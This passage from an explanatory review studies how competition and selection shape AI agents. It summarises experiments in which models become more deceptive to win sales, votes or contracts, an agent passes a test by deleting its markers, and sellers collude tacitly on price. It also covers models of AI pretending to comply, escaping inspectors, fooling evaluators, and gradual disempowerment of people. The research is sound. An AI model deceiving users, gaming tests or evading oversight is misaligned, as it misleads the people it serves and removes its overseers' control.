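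On a standard set of math problems, agents that could write only short answers improved from 15.9% to 57.0% in the best run. A single agent on the same model without that restriction scored 51.9%. The market averaged 43.9% across runs, so it greatly improved weak agents but didn't usually beat the single strong one. Selection was only one cause of the improvement, because a model also rewrote the prompts of bankrupt agents to correct their mistakes.

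In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, Pasichnyk (2026) placed agents in a small simulated world where they starved if they ran out of food. They traded most, 29 times, when they needed a moderate amount of food to survive, and only 8 to 12 times at the lowest and highest food requirements in the main series. Most settings had only one run. Each game also started afresh, with no strategies inherited from the last, so the experiment tested how agents react to scarcity, not how selection changes them.

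### Models trained to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) used training to change how models behaved. They had two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for congressional candidates and social media posts about news articles. They instructed the models to stay truthful. A model wrote two versions for each product, candidate or article. GPT-4o-mini then played an audience of 20 different people and picked the version that most of them preferred.

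The researchers trained each model to write more like the winning versions. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the audience members thought of both versions. Afterward, the researchers used GPT-4o to check the texts for several kinds of harmful content.

The paper's abstract reports a 6.3% increase in sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% gain in social media engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. Only in the social media pair do both figures come from the same model and training method. The gains in sales, votes and engagement are percentage points above an even split in contests with the untrained model, not extra sales or votes. The table gives matching figures for text feedback.

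| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | Deceptive texts before training | Deceptive texts after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

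Deception usually rose, but from a low base. Llama's sales pitches, for example, included about three more deceptive pitches per thousand. Success and deception didn't always rise together. Qwen's pitches became more deceptive but won hardly any more contests, and Llama's social media posts won more often while containing less disinformation.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by demographics such as age and income instead of biographies. Deceptive sales pitches and populist campaign language increased again, by an average of 18% and 19% respectively. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell slightly. The increases in deceptive pitches and populism therefore look fairly robust, while the others seem to depend on the audience.

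Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions, in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. But they only compared two texts and didn't buy the products. One trained model made up the detail that a watch case was soft silicone, which these readers had no way to check, though a customer who bought the case might find out.

The title of El and Zou's paper refers to Scott Alexander's essay on races that leave every competitor worse off, but the experiment contains no such race, because each trained model competed against an untrained one that never changed in response. El and Zou also chose winning as the goal and trained the models toward it, so there was a goal holder, even though nobody wanted the falsehoods.

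### Bidders that rewrite their own instructions

In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), an agent makes the adjustments. Two AI bidders compete for a client's contract in each of 50 scenarios. In one, the client wants an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. The first bidder can build it for $3,500 but needs 21 days, while the other needs only 10 days but charges at least $6,500. Neither can honestly meet the client's conditions, so both have a reason to lie.

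GPT-4o plays the client and sees only what the bidders tell it. A second copy checks the bidders' statements against the facts but never informs the client. Once, after a five-round session, one bidder learns whether it won, reflects on why and rewrites its own instructions.

When the instructions didn't mention deception, GPT-5 won 6% of contracts before the revision and 48% after it. The share of its statements that contained a false claim rose from 64% to 78%. All six models changed in the same direction. Competition made their false claims more frequent but didn't introduce them, since each model already made at least one in 84–94% of sessions before any revision.

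The gain in contracts is difficult to interpret. The "before" figures come from one-shot bidding, in which the two bidders' reported wins add up to only 4–12% of contracts, although the client was told to name a winner. In live debates between two models, where neither bidder revised anything, one of them nearly always won.

In a smaller test with ten scenarios, the researchers advised some agents not to lie because getting caught would ruin their reputation. Gemini 2.5 Pro then won every contract and made false claims in about 40% of its statements, compared with 82% when it had revised its strategy without advice. But its total number of false claims per session rose, because each deceptive statement contained more of them.

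Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning that no alternative can displace it once everyone uses it. Testing that claim requires a population in which strategies spread or die out. In their experiment, a single agent revises its plan for winning, so they studied what a goal holder learns from a loss.

### Two sellers with one adviser

*Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (Tian, 2026) describes an experiment in which a model outside the market revises the sellers' instructions. Two agents running on GPT-5.2 each sell one product for 30 periods. They can see each other's prices but not each other's costs or profits. The outside model then reads both sellers' records and rewrites their shared instructions to raise their combined profit. It may recommend general strategies but not specific prices, and it repeats the process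 three times.

The agents charged more than the competitive price even without these instructions. Three rounds of rewriting the instructions barely changed the agents' total profit, but prices became steadier and each seller's profit moved closer to what it would earn if a monopolist set both prices. The rewritten instructions included advice to keep a stable gap to the other seller's price and to raise one's own price when the other's rose. Economists call this tacit collusion, in which competitors keep prices high without an explicit agreement.

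No agent failed and none spread, so there was no selection. The sellers also weren't fully independent. They were like two bakeries that hire the same consultant, show that person both sets of accounts and ask for a higher combined profit, so steady prices are to be expected. The experiment provides little evidence of what competition produces by itself, but it is a reasonable model of rivals who buy pricing advice from the same company.

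### Pricing software at gas stations

Pricing software for gas stations became widely available in Germany in 2017, and German stations' prices are public. Assad, Clark and colleagues used these prices in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024) to study what happened when stations adopted the software.

Nobody publishes a list of the stations that use such software, so the researchers looked for stations whose pricing changed abruptly in at least two ways within four weeks, according to a summary of the study by Clark and Ershov (2023). A station might, for example, start changing its prices more often and reacting faster to competitors. About 20% of stations fit this description, and most of the changes came in mid-2017.

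Stations that buy software may differ from those that don't, so comparing the two groups directly could mislead. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted the software, since headquarters may help pay for new technology. By this method, adoption raised a station's margin, the gap between its price and costs, by about 15%.

Margins rose only at stations that had local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, they rose only if every station adopted, and then by almost 40%. After adoption, stations became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to match an increase. A station that cuts its price gains few customers if its rival follows within minutes, so it has little reason to cut.

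This is good evidence that the software weakened competition, although the researchers couldn't see whether competing stations used the same product. It isn't evidence of selection, because owners bought the software to earn more and its developers describe it as learning which prices are profitable. The study also measures changes at stations that adopted the software, not whether those stations drove others out of business.

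Newer estimates from Brazil look much smaller. *Premium, Regular, or Collusive?* (Oliveira Neto, 2026) describes an investigation of Aprix, which sells pricing software to gas stations. Aprix explained to clients in a brochure how a price war could leave all of them worse off. Economists at Brazil's competition authority estimated that clients' prices rose by 0.5–0.8% for gasoline and 0.7–1.1% for ethanol, relative to prices at other stations in the same municipality.

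The gap between the two countries is smaller than it seems, because the Brazilian figures are percentages of the price and the German ones are percentages of the margin. If the margin is a tenth of the price, a 15% higher margin adds 1.5% to the price. The Brazilian method could also miss part of the effect, since stations near an Aprix client may raise their prices too. But the economists didn't know exactly when stations adopted the software, and they warned that other factors could explain the difference. Aprix settled in April 2026 without a finding of collusion. It agreed to keep its clients' data separate and not to require them to follow its recommendations.

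A California lawsuit goes further, alleging that a tool from the software company Kalibrate helps nearly all the fuel stations in an area raise prices at the same time, according to Fortune (2026). Evidence also comes from outside the fuel business. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) cites a study of US apartment rents by Calder-Wang and Kim.

Pricing software doesn't always raise prices. In a laboratory experiment, *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), market prices ended up lower when people received an algorithm's recommendations or let it decide than when they set prices themselves. Another experiment, *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026), found that advice from a language model alone didn't raise prices. Prices rose most when participants were nudged to avoid price wars and given a one-click option to adopt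 a coordinating strategy. The software's default options may therefore matter more than whether a person or a program sets the price.

### Buyers who check and sellers with reputations

The simulated buyers were unusually easy to fool. The token market kept paying for wrong answers indefinitely, and the client in the bidding experiment never learned that the online shop would be late. In real markets, many buyers inspect what they get and stop paying for bad work.

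The figures from the arithmetic markets give a rough idea of how much checking would help. Suppose buyers pay 500 units per answer but nothing for answers they find to be wrong, and agents still pay for their tokens. A careful agent writes 443 tokens and is right 94% of the time, while a careless one writes 160 and is right 10% of the time.

| Share of answers that buyers check | Careful agent's profit per answer | Careless agent's profit per answer |
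|---|---|---|
| None | 57 | 340 |
| Half | 42 | 115 |
| All | 27 | −110 |

The careful agent comes out ahead only if buyers check more than about two-thirds of the answers. Checking arithmetic costs almost nothing, so buyers could easily check that many. Checking a legal opinion or a medical report can cost nearly as much as writing one, so markets for these are more likely to select for cheap, bad work.

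Reputation could change the bidding results even more. Suppose a satisfied client hires the same bidder ten times, while a client who hires a liar discovers the lie after the first contract and never hires that bidder again. A liar that wins 48% of first contracts then gets 48 contracts from every 100 clients. An honest bidder that wins only 5% of first contracts gets 50. The honest bidder loses this advantage if clients hire only once and don't warn each other, or if they never discover the lie.

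The gas station studies can't show how often buyers would catch such deception, because gasoline is much the same everywhere and drivers can read the price from the road. This field evidence covers only sellers charging more for a familiar product. The evidence on deception and falling quality comes from simulations in which buyers couldn't learn from a bad purchase.

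## When selection favors AI that benefits people: two models

In the simulated arithmetic markets, either careful or careless agents spread, depending on which were more profitable. Two mathematical models address the more general question of when selection would spread AI behavior that benefits people. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, the financial economist Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao study AI systems that need people's help to recover from failures. The neuroscientist Kenneth Harris studies AI systems that design their own successors while people decide how much computing power each one gets.

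### Why identical copies may do better by acting differently

The first model builds on an effect that arises when many copies of an AI system share the same risk. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) illustrates this effect with a lineage of agents that can either finish a task or obey a rule that conflicts with it. The environment rewards finishing the task in 80% of generations and obeying the rule in the other 20%. All copies in a generation face the same conditions, and only those that choose the rewarded action have successors.

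A copy has its best chance of a reward, 80%, if it always finishes the task. But if every copy does this, the whole lineage disappears the first time the environment rewards obedience. The Kelly criterion, applied to copies instead of dollars, implies that the lineage grows fastest in the long run if 80% of its copies finish the task and 20% obey the rule, even though a typical copy then earns a reward only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

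### Helping people as insurance

Lo and Zhao apply the same reasoning to AI systems that can help people. Copies of one model share software, data centers and power supplies, so a single failure can stop them all. Each copy is either aligned, spending a fraction c of its resources on a service to people, or self-directed, spending everything on multiplying. These terms describe only behavior, and the results don't depend on what an AI system wants. Every copy in a lineage has the same probability f of being aligned, and the next generation inherits f.

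A generation is one cycle of training and deployment. In a normal generation, a self-directed copy leaves m copies and an aligned one leaves m(1 − c). With probability p, a shared failure strikes instead. Each copy then leaves h_A copies through AI's own ability to recover, plus another h_H if people restore it. People restore an aligned copy with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately they target their help. If people give no other rewards, the lineage's long-run growth rate is

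growth = p ln[h_A + h_H(fs + (1 − f)(1 − s))] + (1 − p) ln[m(1 − fc)]

Like Kelly's rule, the formula uses logarithms, so one disastrous generation can cancel out several good ones.

Suppose a shared failure strikes in 10% of generations. In normal generations, a self-directed copy leaves 2 copies and an aligned one leaves 1.5. After a failure, a self-directed copy leaves 0.1 and an aligned one leaves 1, because people restore only the copies that helped them. The table follows four lineages through ten generations, with a failure in one generation.

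| Share of aligned behavior | Growth factor in a normal generation | Growth factor after a failure | Size after ten generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 0.10 | 51 times the start |
| 30% | 1.85 | 0.37 | 94 times the start |
| 60% | 1.70 | 0.64 | 76 times the start |
| 100% | 1.50 | 1.00 | 38 times the start |

A 30% share does at least as well as any other. Comparing averages alone would not reveal this, since a self-directed copy leaves 1.81 copies on average and an aligned one only 1.45.

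When targeting is better than chance, the best share is

best f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/(2s − 1)

where a negative result counts as 0 and a result above 1 counts as 1. The first term is the value of aligned behavior as insurance, or what Lo and Zhao call a hedge. It rises with the frequency of failures and falls with the cost of helping. The second term subtracts for help that goes to self-directed copies by mistake, and the third for AI's own ability to recover. In the example, people make no mistakes, h_A is 0.1 and h_H is 0.9, so the best share is 0.4 − 0 − 0.1 = 0.3.

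If people restored all copies equally, a copy of either kind would leave 0.55 copies after a failure. Aligned behavior would then be a disadvantage in generations without a failure and no help after one, so the best share of aligned copies would be zero. The best share would also be zero if AI could recover well enough by itself for a self-directed copy to leave 0.8 copies after a failure. People's help would still raise that number to 1.7 for an aligned copy, but a fully self-directed lineage would lose only a fifth of its copies in one generation out of ten. That loss is too small to justify the disadvantage of aligned behavior in the other nine.

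A benefit that all lineages share doesn't affect which one spreads, just as pollution that hurt all firms equally didn't affect which type spread. Suppose aligned copies make people richer, and people build more data centers. If self-directed lineages can use the data centers too, the aligned ones gain no advantage.

### How the insurance loses its value

In the example, the best share falls from 30% to 16% if people target their help with 90% accuracy. It reaches zero at about 82% accuracy, even though people would still restore 82% of the aligned copies and only 18% of the self-directed ones. With perfect targeting, the best share reaches zero once AI can leave 0.4 copies without help after a failure.

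The limits are tighter when failures are rarer. If failures occur in 2% of generations and helping uses 10% of a copy's resources, no degree of accuracy can sustain aligned behavior once AI's ability to restore itself reaches about a fifth of people's ability to restore it.

Rewards in normal times are more dependable. If people give aligned copies enough extra resources to make up for what they lose by helping, those copies do at least as well as other copies in normal generations and better after failures. Selection then favors fully aligned behavior, however rare failures are.

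Without such rewards, the arrangement works only if AI keeps depending on people, and selection can end that dependence. A lineage might spend resources on its own backups instead of on helping. In the example, an aligned copy spends a quarter of its resources on helping and gets 0.9 extra copies after a failure, a return of 3.6 per unit spent. If backups return more than that, selection eliminates helping entirely instead of producing a mix of helping and backups.

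Growth alone can have the same effect. If people's total capacity to restore AI is fixed, a larger AI population means less help for each copy. In the example, the best share would fall to 20% when the population doubled and to zero when it quadrupled.

People might also stop targeting their help, because it takes time and money to find out which AI systems have been useful, while everyone may benefit when AI becomes more helpful. Lo and Zhao divide people into two inherited types, those who target their help and those who don't. If both types benefit equally from aligned AI, those who don't target always do better, and targeting dies out. If those who target keep some of the benefit for themselves, targeting can spread, but only if enough people already do it, because a few people can't change which AI lineages grow.

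Inheritance poorly describes how people choose which AI systems to support, since a company can change its purchasing policy in a week. But people are still tempted to leave the checking to others, like the fish farmers who each saved money by going without a filter.

### When the helpful share is too small

Selection settles on the share of aligned behavior that is best for AI growth, which may be less than people need. Lo and Zhao assume that aligned behavior speeds up human population growth and self-directed behavior slows it down. Both effects get stronger as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. If the effects have no upper limit and AI can outgrow people without their help, the human population survives in the long run only if the aligned share is above

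required share = harm / (harm + benefit)

where harm and benefit are the effects of equal amounts of each behavior. If the two are equally large, people need a share above 50%, and the 30% in the example is not enough. The human population would shrink toward zero while almost a third of AI behavior was still helping it.

An AI population that can't recover by itself is less dangerous. As the human population shrinks, people can restore fewer AI copies, so each failure reduces the AI population more. The harm then eases and the human population recovers. In this version of the model, AI can never drive the human population to zero.

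When AI can recover by itself but people's help still matters, luck may decide the outcome. In one set of 1,000 simulations with the same starting point, the aligned share passed the required level within ten human generations in 52% of runs. Lo and Zhao describe two runs in detail. In one, five failures in the first human generation slowed AI down long enough for the human population to grow and become a more valuable source of help. In the other, with only one failure, AI grew too quickly and people died out.

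To see how hard the required share is to reach, Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 random combinations of values. Selection favored enough aligned behavior in only 2.4% of them, even though they assumed AI couldn't restore itself. The figure rose to 36.4% when people also gave rewards worth 20% of a copy's normal output. These percentages depend on the ranges Lo and Zhao chose, so they aren't estimates of humanity's chances. The most uncertain value is how often failures wipe out every copy that nobody restores, because there is no record of such failures.

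### Penalties, and what happens after they end

People could penalize bad behavior instead of rewarding good behavior, by limiting how many new copies a self-directed system gets. Lo and Zhao compare four kinds of AI system in a simple setting without failures or rewards. Self-directed systems risk a penalty if inspectors catch them. Compliant systems use 10% of their resources on actually helping people, pretenders use 15% on looking helpful, and escapees use 20% on reaching computers that people don't control. Inspectors misjudge 10% of self-directed systems and 10% of compliant ones, but they never catch a pretender or an escapee. The table gives each kind's growth, where 1 is the growth of a self-directed system without penalties.

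| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Pretending | Escaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 |

Compliance wins only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. A weaker penalty doesn't offset the disadvantage of helping, and a stronger one harms the compliant systems that inspectors misjudge so much that pretenders overtake them.

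The upper limit depends on the assumption that pretending always works. If inspectors caught pretenders as often as they wrongly punished compliant systems, compliance would beat pretending at any penalty, because it takes fewer resources in this model. But if pretending took fewer resources than complying and still fooled everyone, no penalty would make compliance win.

To penalize AI systems, people also need to be able to manage without them. In an extension of the model, people who keep this ability have fewer children in normal times but survive when AI fails. If they have 30% fewer children and AI fails in 6% of human generations, selection favors keeping the ability only 20% of the time. If fully independent people could impose a 50% penalty on AI, people who keep the ability 20% of the time could impose only a 10% penalty, which is too weak if helping people puts AI at a 20% disadvantage.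 More reliable AI would weaken selection for the ability and so leave people with less control over AI.

The effects of successful controls may not last. Once the controls end, the population moves toward the share of aligned behavior that the new conditions favor, provided a lineage with that share remains. Suppose helping people reduces an AI's reproduction by 5% per generation, AI goes through 50 generations in one human generation, and people help all copies equally. If failures are rare, the size of a fully aligned lineage relative to a self-directed one falls to about 8% of its starting value in that time.

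The decline is slower if people continue to target their help. In three simulated cases, the aligned share averaged at least 87% during the first human generation after controls ended, but it was falling toward levels between 20% and 48%. It typically took 12 to 45 human generations to get close to those levels. Good behavior soon after controls end is therefore weak evidence that it will last.

Training can undo good behavior much faster. Brennan and colleagues model an agent that adjusts its behavior based on what has earned rewards. Suppose people have rewarded it 100 times for obeying a rule, and it then moves to a sandbox where an automated scorer checks only whether it finished the task. The agent takes 100 rounds to start breaking the rule half the time, but after 12 rounds it is more likely than not to have broken it at least once. An agent that gives each new experience a weight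 of 10% and gradually forgets old ones reaches the halfway point within 7 rounds, no matter how long people trained it. Such an agent would have to keep returning to people to stay well behaved.

### AI systems that design their successors

Lo and Zhao begin with a fixed set of behaviors, while Harris asks what happens when AI systems keep inventing new designs. The possible programs form a tree that starts from a single program, and each program proposes successors with certain probabilities. The process never returns to an earlier point on the tree, whereas a mutation in DNA can reverse an earlier one. People set each program's fitness, meaning how much computing power its successors get, but they don't choose the designs.

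A program's own fitness says little about how its descendants will do. Harris therefore defines a lineage exponent, the average factor by which the program's line of descendants grows per generation in the very long run:

lineage exponent = limit of (size of the lineage after t generations)^(1/t) as t grows

A lineage's exponent equals the long-run geometric mean of its average fitness. Suppose average fitness alternates between 1 and 4 in one lineage and stays at 2.2 in another. The first has the higher ordinary average, 2.5, but its exponent is only 2, because multiplying by 1 and then by 4 gives the same growth as doubling twice. After ten generations, the first lineage has grown 1,024-fold and the second about 2,656-fold.

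A program's exponent is at least as high as that of any of its descendants, because their growth counts toward its own. Exponents therefore never rise along a line of descent, and in the long run only branches that keep the original program's exponent can keep a share of the population. In one of Harris's examples, the first program has a fitness of 1, and every program has two equally likely successors, one fitter and one less fit. Fitness changes by 1/2 at the first step, 1/4 at the second, 1/8 at the third and so on. A branch that steps down at the start can never rise above 1, while a branch that always steps up approaches 2. After even one downward step, a branch's share of the population eventually vanishes.

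Fitness rises in that example because there is always a better branch for selection to favor. But if every program designs exactly one successor, and each successor is half as fit as its parent, fitness falls toward zero. Selection can't prevent this because there are no competing successors. An AI system might design a worse successor because, as Harris notes, a temporary decline may be a necessary step toward a better design later.

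Fitness does rise under what Harris calls the locking condition. Every program must have at least some fixed chance, say 5%, of producing a locked copy of itself, which then produces only identical copies with the same fitness. Suppose the best fitness designs can ever reach is 3, and one program reaches 2.9. Its locked copies multiply by 2.9 in every later generation, however badly its other designs turn out. Programs that are much less fit multiply more slowly, so their share of the population shrinks. Harris proves that average fitness then approaches the highest reachable value and that nearly the whole population ends up close to it. Nearly all programs also end up locked, so they no longer design anything new.

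A weaker condition, which requires only a fixed chance that a successor is at least as fit as its parent, doesn't guarantee this. It sets a lower bound on long-run growth, but average fitness can keep rising and falling.

The proof also requires fitness to have an upper limit. Without one, a new program can be so successful that its descendants swamp all earlier programs, including locked copies. If most of its designs are useless, almost 95% of the population could be useless at that moment, even with a 5% chance of locking and an enormous average fitness.

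High fitness doesn't guarantee safety either. One bad program might be enough to cause a catastrophe, even if nearly all the others are close to the best.

### Why rewarding approval also rewards deception

People might give computing power to the AI systems that seem most useful to them. Harris considers a program whose fitness is the sum of two parts, one from real ability and one from deceiving the people who evaluate it. Its successors inherit the two parts independently. If the locking condition holds and fitness has an upper limit, selection pushes both parts to their highest reachable values.

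Suppose ability can add up to 2 to a program's fitness and deception up to 1. An honest program with full ability has a fitness of 2, while an equally able program that deceives as well as possible has a fitness of 3. If they start in equal numbers, the deceptive one has about 58 times as many descendants after ten generations. Better ability doesn't remove this advantage, because deception adds to fitness at every level of it.

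Selection would instead favor honesty if misleading evaluators took so much computing power that a program lost more through lower ability than it gained through deception.

Harris suggests basing rewards on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, instead of human judgment. Selection would then no longer favor programs that fool people, but programs might still exploit flaws in the test. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) mentions an experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of AI agents that rewrite their own code. One agent got a perfect score on a test for made-up tool use by deleting the markers the test relied on.

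The same paper compares how quickly different kinds of evolution adjust to a change in the environment. In its main example, the best-adapted lineage starts as one 10,000th of the population. Selection alone takes about 145 generations to reduce the growth lost to poor adaptation by 99%. If agents also learn and pass on what they have learned, it takes 22 generations. If they also try out a variant of themselves in each generation, it takes about 6. But when the test they use to judge their progress is wrong, more searching only brings them to the wrong behavior sooner, while their scores keep improving.

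Selection can correct the mistake if real results still determine which lineages grow, but this can take a very long time. In the example, the best response is to take a certain action 60% of the time. If a faulty test leads most agents to settle on 55%, a lineage that stays at 60% grows only about 0.5% faster per generation and needs roughly 1,800 generations to reach half the population.

### Which assumptions the conclusions depend on

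The insurance argument depends on failures hitting many copies at once. If each copy in the example faced an independent 10% risk, some would survive every generation, and the lineage would grow at the average rate. Selection would then favor fully self-directed behavior, with a growth rate of 1.81 compared with 1.45.

The argument also depends on the copies acting independently. If all copies in a lineage did the same thing in any generation, there would be no mix of behaviors to soften a failure, and selection would favor one extreme or the other. In the example, it would favor fully self-directed behavior, which grew 51-fold in the table, over fully aligned behavior, which grew 38-fold. This may be the most doubtful assumption for real AI systems, because copies of one model often respond alike to the same situation.

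Inheritance matters just as much, because the 30% lineage wins only if its successors keep the same tendency to help. If they redesigned themselves in every generation, as in Harris's model, the tendency could disappear before a failure made it an advantage. Lo and Zhao assume faithful copying, which Harris has to add through the locking condition.

Harris assumes that a program's fitness doesn't depend on which other programs are present. This rules out cases like the market with dirty firms. If AI systems competed for the same customers or could sabotage one another, a locked copy's fitness might fall as its rivals changed, and the proof that average fitness rises would no longer apply. Harris also leaves out communication and strategy among AI systems.

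The two models conflict most over human judgment. Lo and Zhao's model depends on people recognizing which AI systems have helped them, while Harris warns that selection will favor systems that fool the people judging them. Lo and Zhao include pretenders in their analysis of penalties, but they assume that pretenders don't fool the people who later decide which copies to restore. If lineages could evolve ways to fool those people too, targeting would become less accurate over time, and aligned behavior could lose its advantage.

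## The argument that competition takes control from people

People might lose control of an economy even if every AI system did roughly what its owner asked. Human control means people's practical ability to set, correct and stop what firms, states and AI systems do. Some researchers argue that competition will push firms and states to hand over one decision after another to AI systems until people lose this ability. The argument first appeared in stories.

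### Companies that no longer need people

Alexander (2016), in *Ascended Economy?*, imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor wants to improve the world, the workers want to support their families, the chief executive wants a yacht, and the customer wants to drive a child to soccer practice. The company replaces the inventor, the workers and the executive with software and robots, because each change raises profits. Then an automated fund buys the shares, and the batteries go into trucks that haul raw materials for other automated companies. If this happened everywhere, the economy could keep growing without serving anyone.

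Alexander had trouble explaining how such an economy would get started. A steel company and a maker of mining robots could in principle trade steel for robots forever, but nobody has a reason to pay for that. The first companies have to sell to people, the next ones to those companies, and the original investors are people too. The loop could arise by accident, as when two pricing programs reacted to each other and raised the price of a book on fly genetics above $20 million. Small errors could also add up. If a hundred layers of companies separate a mine from consumers, and each layer passes on 99% of what the one before it wanted, only about 37% of what consumers want reaches the mine. That calculation assumes nobody corrects the errors, but customers usually complain when a mine ships the wrong ore. Alexander didn't expect this future, because he thought a sudden leap in AI would come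 first.

In the Production Web, a scenario from Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, people lose control through competition rather than by accident. Software that advises managers becomes good enough to replace them, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The automated companies trade increasingly with each other until, as a group, they need no outside suppliers. Their former workers retire on generous terms and enjoy cheap goods. By the time people agree that the companies are not serving them, they are too dependent on the companies to stop them. The companies then use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't.

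Critch tells the story in four versions:

| Version | What happens differently |
|---|---|
| 1a | Software replaces managers first, and companies abandon slow, human-run banks for digital currencies |
| 1b | Software replaces engineers first |
| 1c | Banks automate and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and grow faster |
| 1d | Automated trading organizations make deals with almost every major company within 150 days and give away houses and food |

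All four end the same way. Critch argues that the order of events doesn't matter if competitive pressure is a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to reach the same outcome whichever agents carry out the steps.

### Gradual disempowerment

In January 2025 the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit and several co-authors made a fuller argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today, they argue, partly because people steer them by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems depend on people's work and thought. Both this control and this dependence would weaken if AI did the work, and a loss in one area could cause losses in the others. For example, companies that profit from AI could lobby for laws that favor it, while AI-written media made those laws popular. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*,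 describes the predicted result as a slow drift, without a sudden takeover, in which institutions stop serving human interests.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two kinds of loss. People are relatively disempowered if their share of influence shrinks, even if they live better than before. They are absolutely disempowered if they can no longer secure what they need. Suppose people control all 100 units of an economy's output. If the economy grows to 2,000 units and people control 10% of it, they have 200 units, twice as much as before, but little say over the rest. If their share later falls to 1% of 5,000 units, they have 50, half of what they started with.

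The argument can be laid out in steps:

1. Handing work and decisions to AI pays.
2. Firms and states that refuse lose ground to those that don't.
3. Firms and states serve people partly because they need people's labor, spending and consent, so they will serve people less as AI replaces these.
4. Owners and governments will not or cannot correct the drift.
5. The loss of control is hard to reverse.
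6. Therefore, people are likely to lose control for good, even if no AI system sets out to take it.

### How much people already delegate

AI companies have gone furthest in handing work to AI. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (Infobae, October 2026) takes the figure in its title from a securities filing by the AI company Anthropic. According to the filing, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing the code themselves.

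These figures show that Anthropic finds delegation worthwhile, but they don't measure who decides what to build or how much of the 45-fold increase in code is useful. The increase also makes review harder. In the time it once took to read all of a day's code, an engineer can now read about 2% of it. Unless better tools or other AI systems help them review the rest, people can therefore remain formally in charge while seeing less and less of what they approve.

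Another figure more closely measures the delegation of decisions. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work and could presumably have stopped it. Anthropic also has unusual skill with AI and good reason to use its own product, so neither figure is strong evidence of how quickly a bank or a bakery chain will follow.

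The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, provides evidence from other kinds of work. AI agents attempt real freelance projects that clients paid for, and graders judge whether each result is at least as good as a human professional's. At first, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for two other leading models.

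That is very fast progress, but agents still fall short on most projects, and a client who can't tell in advance which ones will fail has to check them all. The index also doesn't measure whether clients have stopped hiring people, or whether an agent could make years of connected decisions for a company. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that large-scale replacement of workers is much less certain than business rhetoric suggests. The index's rise weakens that argument more for separate projects than for whole jobs.

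Delegating work to AI can reduce people's control long before AI replaces anyone completely. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with AI agents acting alone. Such teams might win because they are faster, even if their work reflects people's values less well than work done without AI. For example, a newspaper could keep all its editors, have them accept most of an AI assistant's suggestions, and outsell a newspaper whose editors write everything themselves.

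### What it costs to refuse

The second premise is about speed as well as cost. Two groups of people might each have an AI. Group A tells its AI to make the group as powerful as possible. Group B gives the same instruction but adds that its members must stay in charge. If that condition ever rules out the most profitable course, group A will gain on group B.

How fast A gains share depends on how much the condition slows B's growth. If it slows B only slightly, B loses share but still grows richer, like the fund that spent 1% of its wealth a year. But if the two groups start with equal wealth, A grows 10% a year, and staying in charge lowers B's growth from 10% to 5%, B has about 10% as much as A after 50 years. The gap becomes dangerous if A can use its greater wealth to take B's property or to buy influence over the laws that protect it.

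Real firms often survive despite falling behind. A reviewer of Critch's essay objected that nearly all of its stories assume that a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change. In practice, the reviewer argued, big companies can stay inefficient for years, and customers can object. The evidence on firms' growth supports the reviewer, because more productive firms gain only slowly on less productive ones. Cheap copying of AI agents might let them gain faster, but nobody has measured how much faster.

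The pressure may be stronger between states, which have no court to protect them from each other. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a large collection of AI agents rivals a skilled workforce and so turns capital into labor. A country's power would then depend less on its population and more on how many advanced AI chips it has. A government that kept people in every job to keep humans in control could become weaker than a neighbor with a tenth of its population.

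### Why firms and states serve people

If power no longer depends on population, governments have less reason to keep their people healthy, educated and content. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on the tokens that AI systems process, compares this to the "resource curse" of states that get most of their money from oil instead of from taxes on people's work. It gives Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples, and says most of their citizens live in abject poverty.

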